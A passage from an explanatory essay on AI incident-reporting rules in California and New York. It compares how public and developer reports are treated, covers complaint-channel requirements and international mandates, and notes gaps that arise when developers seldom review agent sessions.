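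Reports from the public also carry less weight. In both states, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. California's annual summary will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so a user's report might not even be counted in the published totals. Outsiders can't look for the report themselves either, because the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

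A more useful provision for everyday failures may be SB 53's requirement that developers publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new frontier model. According to Wei and Heim, China went further in 2023 by requiring generative AI providers to create channels for users to report problems. They also list South Korea among the places with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, whereas Mengesha and colleagues found no mandates for AI incidents outside the EU, California and New York. The disagreement may come from how they define an incident, since China's rule on reporting to the government concerns illegal content. Complaint channels will still miss failures that users don't see as problems.

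The American duties to report also begin only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one happened. If the agent runs on someone else's computer, the developer may not find out unless the user mentions it. Neither state's reporting rules require developers to review sessions at random, so a developer that seldom checks sessions and whose users stay silent could comply without reporting any incidents.
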